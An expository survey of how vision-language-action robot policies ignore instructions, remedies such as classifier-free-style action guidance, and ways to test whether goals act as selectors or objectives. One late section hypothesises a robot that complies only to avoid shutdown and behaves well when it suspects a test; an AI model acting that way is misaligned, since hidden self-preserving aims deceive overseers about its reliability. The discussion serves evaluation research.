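Suppose a bowl is 10 cm to the left of the gripper, at −10, and a plate is 10 cm to the right, at +10. The robot usually lifts the bowl, so without an instruction it would move to −8 (a_u). When someone asks for the plate, it moves to −2 (a_c). The instruction shifts the movement 6 cm toward the plate, but not far enough to reach it. Guidance multiplies this shift by w. With w = 1, the robot still moves to −2. With w = 1.5, it moves to −8 + 1.5 × 6 = +1, and with w = 3 it reaches the plate at +10. With w = 4, it overshoots to +16. If the instruction had no effect, a_c and a_u would be equal and no value of w would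 help.

Fang and colleagues used w = 1.5 for π0 and π0.5, and w = 3 for OpenVLA-OFT, which relies more on the scene. They found that excessive values made the robots' movements less accurate. They obtained a_u either by running the same model without the instruction or by training a separate vision-only model. The table shows the results for π0.5 on LIBERO-CF.

| Guidance | Touched named object | Completed the request | Completed the usual task |
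|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.8% | 13.2% | 60.9% |
| Same model, instruction removed | 40.5% | 16.8% | 43.5% |
| Separate vision-only model | 46.3% | 21.7% | 36.2% |

The separate model probably works better because a missing instruction disrupts π0.5 in other ways, which makes its a_u a poor estimate of what the scene alone suggests. With the separate model, completion of the usual task fell by 24.7 percentage points but completion of the requested task rose by only 8.5, so guidance is evidently better at preventing the wrong task than at getting the right one done.

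Image generators use a similar kind of guidance, and their developers usually prepare for it by removing the text from some training examples. When Fang and colleagues tried this on π0.5, the robot touched the named object in only 9.5% of episodes in the CF-Spatial scenes, compared with 39.3% for the ordinary model without guidance. Training on examples without instructions seems to have taught the model to act without relying on them.

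Guidance can also make the instruction shortcut worse, because a_c − a_u includes every effect of the instruction, which may include a pull towards where the object used to be. Suppose someone has moved a can of soup from −10 to +10, and the robot would stay at 0 without an instruction. The word "soup" shifts the movement by +1 through the image-mediated route, which locates the can, and by −4 through the direct route, which reflects where it used to be. The robot therefore moves to −3, and guidance with w = 1.5 sends it to −4.5, further from the soup. Zhang and colleagues found this effect in π0.5. Guidance reduced the number of times the robot reached for the moved soup from 21 to 5 in 50 episodes, and the gripper mostly closed on the butter that now stood in the soup's old place.

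Their alternative, pathway-separated guidance, treats the two routes differently. π0.5 produces a movement by starting from random numbers and adjusting them in small steps. If v is the adjustment at one step, the method replaces it with

ṽ = v + αv_g − βv_d

To find v_g, Zhang and colleagues stop the main camera's image positions from reading the object names and measure how much v changes. To find v_d, they stop the movement-generating part from reading the instruction. They set α to 5 and β to 1. In the soup example, treating the adjustments as movements, v is −3, v_g is +1 and v_d is −4. The new value is −3 + 5 + 4 = +6, towards the soup.

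In the Object suite, when the target had swapped places with another object, this raised the share of episodes in which π0.5 first closed its gripper on the target from 22.0% to 52.6%, and its success rate from 16.6% to 40.8%. With counterfactual action guidance, the gripper first closed on the target in 26.6% of episodes, and the success rate was 16.4%. The largest improvement was with a milk carton, which π0.5 had reached in none of 50 episodes and now reached in 46.

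The method needs a usable v_g, and π0.5 doesn't have one for every object. The method didn't help with barbecue sauce, for example. The robot also reached only half of the targets that had moved more than 30 cm. Replacing v_g with a push straight towards the target raised that share to 81%, so even where v_g helps, it is weaker or less accurate than it could be.

In *Stable Language Guidance for Vision–Language–Action Models*, Zhan, Chen and colleagues (2026) introduce Residual Semantic Steering (RSS), which applies the same formula as Fang and colleagues to the model's action scores and also trains the model on reworded instructions. Many of their tests damage the instruction and check whether the robot still does the original task. With a blank instruction, RSS raised π0.5's success rate from 50% to 70%. That is weak evidence of obedience, because a robot that relied more on the scene would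 also improve. On tasks that put familiar objects into new combinations, average success rose only from 50% to 53%.

### What each remedy needs

| Remedy | New data | Retraining | Knowledge of the shortcut |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAST | Generated instructions and movements | Yes | Little |
| ECT | New layouts, unless the data already contain pairs | Yes | Which distinctions the data lack |
| LangForce | No | Yes | Little |
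| Task scrubbing | Only task labels | Yes | A test that separates the cue from the task |
| BayesVLA and APT | No | Yes | Little |
| RSS | Reworded instructions | Yes | Little |
| Counterfactual action guidance | No | Only for the separate vision-only model | That the scene is overriding the instruction |
| Pathway-separated guidance | No | No | Which route in the network carries it |

The two methods that need no retraining are the easiest to try, though running the model twice increased π0.5's planning time for each batch of movements from 80 to about 130 milliseconds. They can only strengthen what the network already does, and Fang and colleagues acknowledge that guidance can't create a missing skill. Pathway-separated guidance also depends on an analysis of one model, and might do little for π0, where blocking either route didn't help.

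Zhang and colleagues compared several of the methods on the same altered versions of the Spatial, Object and Goal suites. "Reached" again refers to where the gripper first closed.

| Model | Original LIBERO, success | Objects moved: reached | Objects moved: success | Instruction changed: reached | Instruction changed: success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 96.7% | 62.6% | 31.7% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
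| π0.5 with counterfactual action guidance | 87.7% | 61.1% | 29.6% | 47.7% | 32.1% |
| π0.5 with pathway-separated guidance | 95.2% | 76.5% | 44.7% | 50.4% | 34.3% |
| APT | 96.1% | 54.9% | 18.8% | 50.1% | 30.9% |
| RSS | 96.6% | 78.7% | 46.1% | 58.8% | 37.1% |

APT does much worse here than in its own paper, where it clearly beat π0.5. Zhang and colleagues left out the Long suite, which could explain some of the disagreement, and the error in the original LIBERO-PRO code could explain more if it affected only one of the two papers. The good result for RSS is also hard to explain, since reworded instructions shouldn't teach the robot to look for a moved object. The figures for pathway-separated guidance may slightly overstate its performance, because Zhang and colleagues chose its settings using some of the starting positions they later tested it on.

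The best of these models completed only 37.1% of changed requests, compared with more than 96% of the original tasks. In some of the failures it dropped or misplaced an object, but in about two fifths of the episodes it reached for the wrong object or for nothing.

Combining remedies works better. Fang and colleagues trained π0.5 on a physical arm with 20 demonstrations of each scene's usual task and zero, one or two of each alternative task. They then requested four of the alternative tasks, ten times each, with and without guidance from a separate vision-only model.

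| Demonstrations of each alternative | Success without guidance | Success with guidance |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| 1 | 8 of 40 | 20 of 40 |
| 2 | 22 of 40 | 30 of 40 |

Two demonstrations of each alternative helped more than guidance alone, which suggests that a developer who can record even a little new data should do that first. With both the demonstrations and guidance, the robot still failed a quarter of the time on requests it had practised.

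## Selecting a behaviour versus specifying an objective

A developer might combine enough remedies that a robot passes every swap test, doing whichever trained task a user names in any trained scene. The robot could still be using the goal input to look up routines in a table. Swap tests on trained goals can't distinguish it from a robot that works out how to achieve each goal, because the two behave differently only in circumstances the table doesn't cover.

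### Two definitions

A goal input is a behaviour selector if training has left the agent with a stock of routines ρ₁, …, ρ_K and the goal picks one of them:

π(a | h, g) = ρ_k(g)(a | h)

Here h is the agent's history of observations and actions, and k(g) is the index of the routine for goal g. A routine can react to camera input, for instance to correct a grasp, so this definition is broader than Chen and colleagues' lookup model. But the goal can't produce a routine that isn't already in the stock.

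A goal input is an objective specification if it sets a condition for success and the agent finds actions that meet it. Let M stand for the dynamics, meaning the probability of each next state given the current state and action. Over some range of goals and circumstances, the agent must satisfy

P(g achieved | π, M) ≥ (1 − δ) × the best achievable probability

for a small δ. The range has to extend beyond what training covered, since within the training range a table can meet the condition too. It can also include changes to M, as long as the agent has had a chance to learn about them.

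A robot that can find the named object may still lack an objective. It might locate the plate anywhere on the table but know only how to grasp it from above. If a shelf hangs over the plate, that robot can't pick it up, while one with an objective might slide the plate out first.

### Three imagined agents

A wheeled robot starts at one side of a room and has to reach a target on the far wall. A pillar stands in the middle. The training targets were 1 m and 2 m to the left of centre (−1 and −2) and to the right (+1 and +2), and the robot learned to pass the pillar on the same side as the target.

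Three kinds of agent could control this robot. A jukebox holds four recorded sequences of steering commands and plays the one whose target is nearest to the requested one. An interpolator blends the recordings, so for a target at +1.5 it averages the steering for +1 and +2. A planner has a model of the room and of how steering moves the robot. It searches for a sequence that the model predicts will end at the target, and corrects the model when a prediction fails.

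| Test | Jukebox | Interpolator | Planner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any trained target | Reaches it | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Target at +1.5 | Stops at +1 or +2 | Reaches it | Reaches it |
| Target at 0, behind the pillar | Stops at −1 or +1 | Hits the pillar | Goes round the pillar |
| Target at +1, box on the usual route | Hits the box | Hits the box | Passes the pillar on the left |
| "Go to +1, then +2" | Goes to one of them | Stops near +1.5 | Goes to both in order |
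| Target at +1, steering reversed | Ends at −1 | Ends at −1 | Reaches it after correcting its model |

The interpolator and the planner can both succeed on held-out goals that lie between trained ones. The target behind the pillar distinguishes them, because averaging a route round the left and a route round the right gives a straight line into the pillar.

### Criteria that separate them

The last three rows of the table suggest three criteria. An agent with an objective should find new means when something blocks the usual one, respond sensibly when a user combines goals, and change its behaviour when its actions start to have different effects.

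A single successful detour is weak evidence that the goal input specifies an objective, because "if blocked, go left" could be another stored routine. The tester should vary the obstacle and check that the robot can physically make the detour.

Combined goals are most informative when the right response depends on each option's chance of success. *General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a maintenance robot that has to either fix a faulty machine or alert an engineer. If the repair works 30% of the time and the robot can find an engineer 80% of the time, it should look for an engineer. If the engineers have gone home, it should try the repair. A robot with a single stored routine for "fix it or tell someone" would do the same thing in both cases.

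Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Agents*, build their definition of an agent on the remaining criterion. For them, an agent is a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. They illustrate this with a mouse on ice, which can go left or right. It ends up on the side it chose with probability 0.75 and otherwise slips to the other side. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left. Going right therefore gets the cheese with probability

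0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

If the ice changes so that the mouse slips three times in four, going right succeeds only 30% of the time and going left succeeds 70% of the time. A mouse that moves towards the cheese in order to get it will switch to going left once it has learned about the new ice.

By this definition a thermostat is not an agent, since it would keep switching on a heater that had begun to cool the room. A policy trained by reinforcement learning is generally not an agent either, because its parameters no longer change after training. But Kenton and colleagues point out that the process that created the system can meet the definition. Designers who knew that the heater would cool the room would have built a different thermostat, and training in a different environment would have produced a different policy.

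A tester therefore has to say whether the test allows retraining. If the jukebox gets four new recordings after the steering changes, it will reach its targets again, but only because its developer pursued those targets. A network with fixed parameters could still adapt if its input included its own history, from which it could infer that steering left now takes it right. A planner whose model never changes would also fail this test, so passing requires more than planning.

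Adapting to a changed environment also requires more knowledge than pursuing new goals does. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) proves that an agent able to adapt to enough changes in its environment must have learned a causal model of it. Richens and colleagues note that new goals in an unchanged environment don't require all of that knowledge. If a warning light and a buzzer always come on together, an agent can plan for any goal without knowing which one triggers the other. It would need to know this to predict whether the buzzer will still sound after someone disconnects the light.

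### Scoring goal-directedness from behaviour

Some researchers score how goal-directed a system looks from its recorded behaviour, without changing its environment. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, compare two explanations of a path through a grid that contains four coloured balloons. A device follows a fixed rule that maps the cell in front of it and its last move to its next move. An agent heads for one of the balloons by the shortest route, with occasional mistakes. If both explanations are equally likely beforehand, Bayes' rule gives

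P(agent | path) = P(path | agent) / (P(path | agent) + P(path | device))

where each probability on the right averages over all the rules or goals of that kind. The table gives the negative logarithm of each probability, so the lower number marks the better explanation.

| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.01 | 37.48 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 20.09 | 45.55 |
| Goes straight to the magenta balloon | 18.16 | 11.31 |
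| Reaches the blue balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.53 | 72.04 |
| Moves at random | 141.64 | 144.11 |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the odds favour an agent by about 940 to 1, but a jukebox that replayed a recording of that path would get the same score as a planner that worked it out. Orseau and colleagues in effect accept this. They consider AlphaGo's policy network, which can choose good Go moves without searching ahead, entirely reactive but still much easier to describe as trying to win. Kenton and colleagues object that a score based only on what a system does could count a rock as an agent if the rock happened to be the right size to block a pipe.

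MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. Suppose a mouse can see which side the cheese is on and goes to that side 80% of the time. Getting the cheese is worth +1 and missing it −1. The method considers policies that choose each action with probability proportional to exp(β × expected value), and picks the β that best predicts the mouse. Here β = ln 2, which gives the right action a probability of 0.8. The score is the average log probability of the mouse's actions under this policy, minus the same average under random guessing:

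(0.8 ln 0.8 + 0.2 ln 0.2) − ln 0.5 ≈ 0.19

A mouse that always gets the cheese scores 0.69, and one that moves at random scores 0.

For a goal-conditioned agent, MacDermott and colleagues say that the instruction has to be part of what the score counts as the target. Suppose a coin toss decides whether a user tells a robot to go left or right, and the robot always obeys. If the target is only where the robot ends up, it goes each way half the time and scores 0. If the target is for its position to match the instruction, it scores 0.69. But a robot that always goes the *wrong* way also scores 0.69, because the measure treats reliably avoiding a goal as equally goal-directed. (MacDermott and colleagues suggest adding a minus sign for such cases.)

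The score also depends on how hard the goal is. In a small grid world, an optimal policy's score fell from 37.8 to 16.8 when the researchers enlarged the goal from one square to three, because more policies could then do well without aiming for it. The score covers only situations in which someone observed the system. On trained goals, the jukebox, the interpolator and the planner would all get the maximum score for reaching their targets, as long as each target had only one best route.

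### What broad competence requires

Richens and colleagues proved that if an agent is competent at a wide enough range of goals, anyone who can query it can recover the dynamics of its environment from its choices. They assume that the environment has finitely many states, the agent can get from any state to any other, and the dynamics never change. They also assume that the agent has at least two actions, sees the full state and doesn't choose at random.

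The simplest goals are conditions on the state and action that the agent must meet now, at the next step or eventually. A user can chain these into sequences and join sequences with "or". The depth n of a goal is the number of simple goals in its longest sequence. The agent must satisfy a regret bound, meaning that its chance of success at every goal up to depth n is at least 1 − δ times the best achievable chance. With δ = 0.2, for example, it must succeed at least 40% of the time at a goal that the best possible agent achieves half the time.

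Suppose that pressing a sticky button opens a door with an unknown probability p, and that the door closes again after each attempt. The tester gives the agent a choice of two ways to succeed:

- turn left, then press the button ten times and have the door open at most k times; or
- turn right, then press the button ten times and have the door open more than k times.

The agent can't influence how often the button works, so it can only bet on the likelier outcome, and its first turn reveals its bet. The tester then repeats the question with different values of k. If p is 0.3, the chances are:

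| k | Door opens at most k times | Door opens more than k times | Better first move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.9% | 85.1% | Right |
| 2 | 38.3% | 61.7% | Right |
| 3 | 65.0% | 35.0% | Left |
| 4 | 85.0% | 15.0% | Left |

An ideal agent switches from right to left at k = 3, so the tester estimates p as 3/10. An agent with δ = 0.2 has to switch at the same point, because turning left at k = 2 would give it a 38.3% chance of success when it needs at least 49.4%. With δ = 0.4 it needs only 37.0%, so it could switch at k = 2, and the tester might estimate p as 0.2. Repeating this for every state, action and next state recovers all of M.

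Ten attempts make a goal of depth 21, because each attempt adds two steps to the first move. In general, the error in the estimate of p is at most

√(2p(1 − p) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)))

With p = 0.3 and δ = 0.2, the limit on the error is about 0.16 at depth 21 and 0.016 at depth 2,001. The limit shrinks towards zero as n grows for any δ below 1, so even an agent that often fails must have accurate information about the dynamics if it meets the bound on very deep goals. But it can still be ignorant of rare events. For p = 0.01 at depth 21, the error can be as large as about 0.035, several times p.

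This result does not apply to agents limited to one-step goals. To open the door at the next step, an agent needs to know only which action is most likely to open it, not how likely it is to work. If every action had the same effect, any choice would be optimal whatever the probabilities were. Richens and colleagues use this case to prove that the choices of an optimal one-step agent give no useful bound on the probabilities.

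They also tested a simpler version of the procedure in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. At depth 50, the average error was 0.157 for agents that had learned from 500 steps of experience and 0.034 for agents that had learned from 10,000. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the regret bound, but the procedure still worked fairly well. All of these agents were planners that had learned a model, so the experiment shows that the procedure can recover a model but doesn't show that other kinds of agent form one.

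*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the theorem to agents that choose partly at random or can't see the full state, provided δ is below one half. The limit on δ is needed because an agent that tossed a coin for its first move could achieve half the best possible chance of success on every either-or goal and reveal nothing. For agents that don't choose at random, Cifuentes also shows that much simpler goals are enough, such as a choice between the door opening on the next attempt and its staying shut for the next r attempts. With p = 0.3, an ideal agent bets on the door staying shut when r is 3 (a 34.3% chance) but not when r is 4 (24.0%). Those two choices place p between 0.276 and 0.318.

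An agent that is broadly competent at deep, combined goals must therefore know something about the dynamics. But Richens and colleagues say the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses its model to plan. In Cifuentes's proof, for example, the ideal agent can act at random after its first move, because the goals have no deadline and it will eventually press the button often enough. All the information is in that first move, which a table could store. Cifuentes adds that a penalty for taking too long might make the result false when the agent can't see the full state.

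The theorem also has little bearing on current robot policies. π0.5 met or nearly met the new requirement in only about a quarter of Chen and colleagues' 381 altered episodes, so it is far less competent than the theorem assumes.

### Whether a large enough table is an objective

One could object that the jukebox fails only because it has too few recordings. With one for every target, obstacle and combination of goals, it would do whatever the planner does, and no test within that range could tell them apart. By Richens and colleagues' theorem, the recordings would even contain the environment's dynamics. On this view, "objective specification" is just selection from a large enough set of routines.

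This is right for any fixed range, and the definition above allows for it. But such tables quickly become too large to build. If a robot can be asked to fetch any ten items in order from a set of ten objects, with repeats allowed, there are ten billion possible requests. No developer can record a routine for each, so a robot that succeeds on a fair sample of them must be putting its behaviour together from parts.

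The parts may still be stored routines, because an agent that only selects stored routines could run ten fetching routines in a row. That would work until one step interfered with another, for example when the first box it delivered blocked the way to the second. The agent would also need new routines for every change in the dynamics. In practice, the distinction between selecting a behaviour and specifying an objective is about how far competence extends beyond training, so a tester who doesn't know what the training covered can't draw it with much confidence.

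### Complying as a means to something else

An agent might meet every criterion above and still have another aim. Suppose two robots fetch whatever the user names. One aims to deliver the object, and the other aims to stay in service and fetches things because useless robots get switched off. Both find detours, handle combined goals and adapt when the steering changes. The better the second robot plans, the more reliably it will comply, so a harder compliance test wouldn't distinguish them. The theorem doesn't distinguish them either, because it concerns what an agent's choices reveal about the dynamics, not why the agent makes them.

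MacDermott and colleagues proved a result which implies that, if the robot's actions affect its future in service only through what it delivers, it will score at least as high for delivering objects as for staying in service. This makes the problem worse for their score, because someone who measured only deliveries would conclude that the robot was strongly directed towards delivering objects.

Kenton and colleagues propose a test that could distinguish the two robots. To find out whether an agent values something for its own sake, the tester cuts the link between that thing and its consequences, makes sure the agent knows the link is cut, and checks whether it still adapts. If the mouse knew that its position no longer affected whether it got the cheese, it would stop adjusting to the ice, which shows that it valued its position only as a means to the cheese. The tester could likewise arrange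 for tonight's shutdown to go ahead whatever the robots deliver, and make sure they know. The robot that aims to stay in service would then have no reason to keep fetching.

But the tester has to guess the other aim before cutting the link to it. Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their method depends on which variables the tester includes, and if the real aim is missing, the method can label a means as the end. The agent must also believe that the link is gone, because a robot that suspected the shutdown was a test would still have reason to keep fetching.

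A reasonable reply is that any behaviour fits countless hidden aims, and that the same doubt applies to a human assistant who is always helpful. A system that only plays back the behaviour its input selects, as a jukebox does, has nothing to gain by complying, and simple shortcuts explain the failures of today's robot arms without any hidden aim. The concern about hidden aims is strongest for agents that can plan and that know something about what happens to them if they don't comply. A perfect compliance record is good evidence of what these agents will do while complying benefits them, but very little evidence of what they will do if that changes.

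### Planners with learned parts

When a goal is written into a planner as an explicit objective, anyone can read what the planner is minimising. This does not guarantee that the planner will obey the goal, because it usually relies on learned networks to predict what its actions will do, estimate the value of distant outcomes or propose actions to consider.

Kenton and colleagues analyse a common design in which an actor chooses the action that a learned critic rates highest. The critic is trained to predict the actual reward, so it adapts when the effects of actions change, but the actor adapts only to the critic. If the critic wrongly gives a high rating to standing next to the plate, the actor will stand there. Richens and colleagues' test agents had a similar weakness. They received their goals in exact logical form and chose the best plan according to their learned models, but errors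 in those models made them fail completely at some goals.

The shortcuts seen in robot arms can return in the same way. Suppose a planner tries to minimise the distance between the gripper and the plate, choosing from a hundred movements proposed by a learned policy. If all hundred go to the bowl, the planner will pick whichever ends nearest the plate. If a learned network supplies the plate's coordinates and always gives its position from training, the planner will send the gripper there, around any obstacles.
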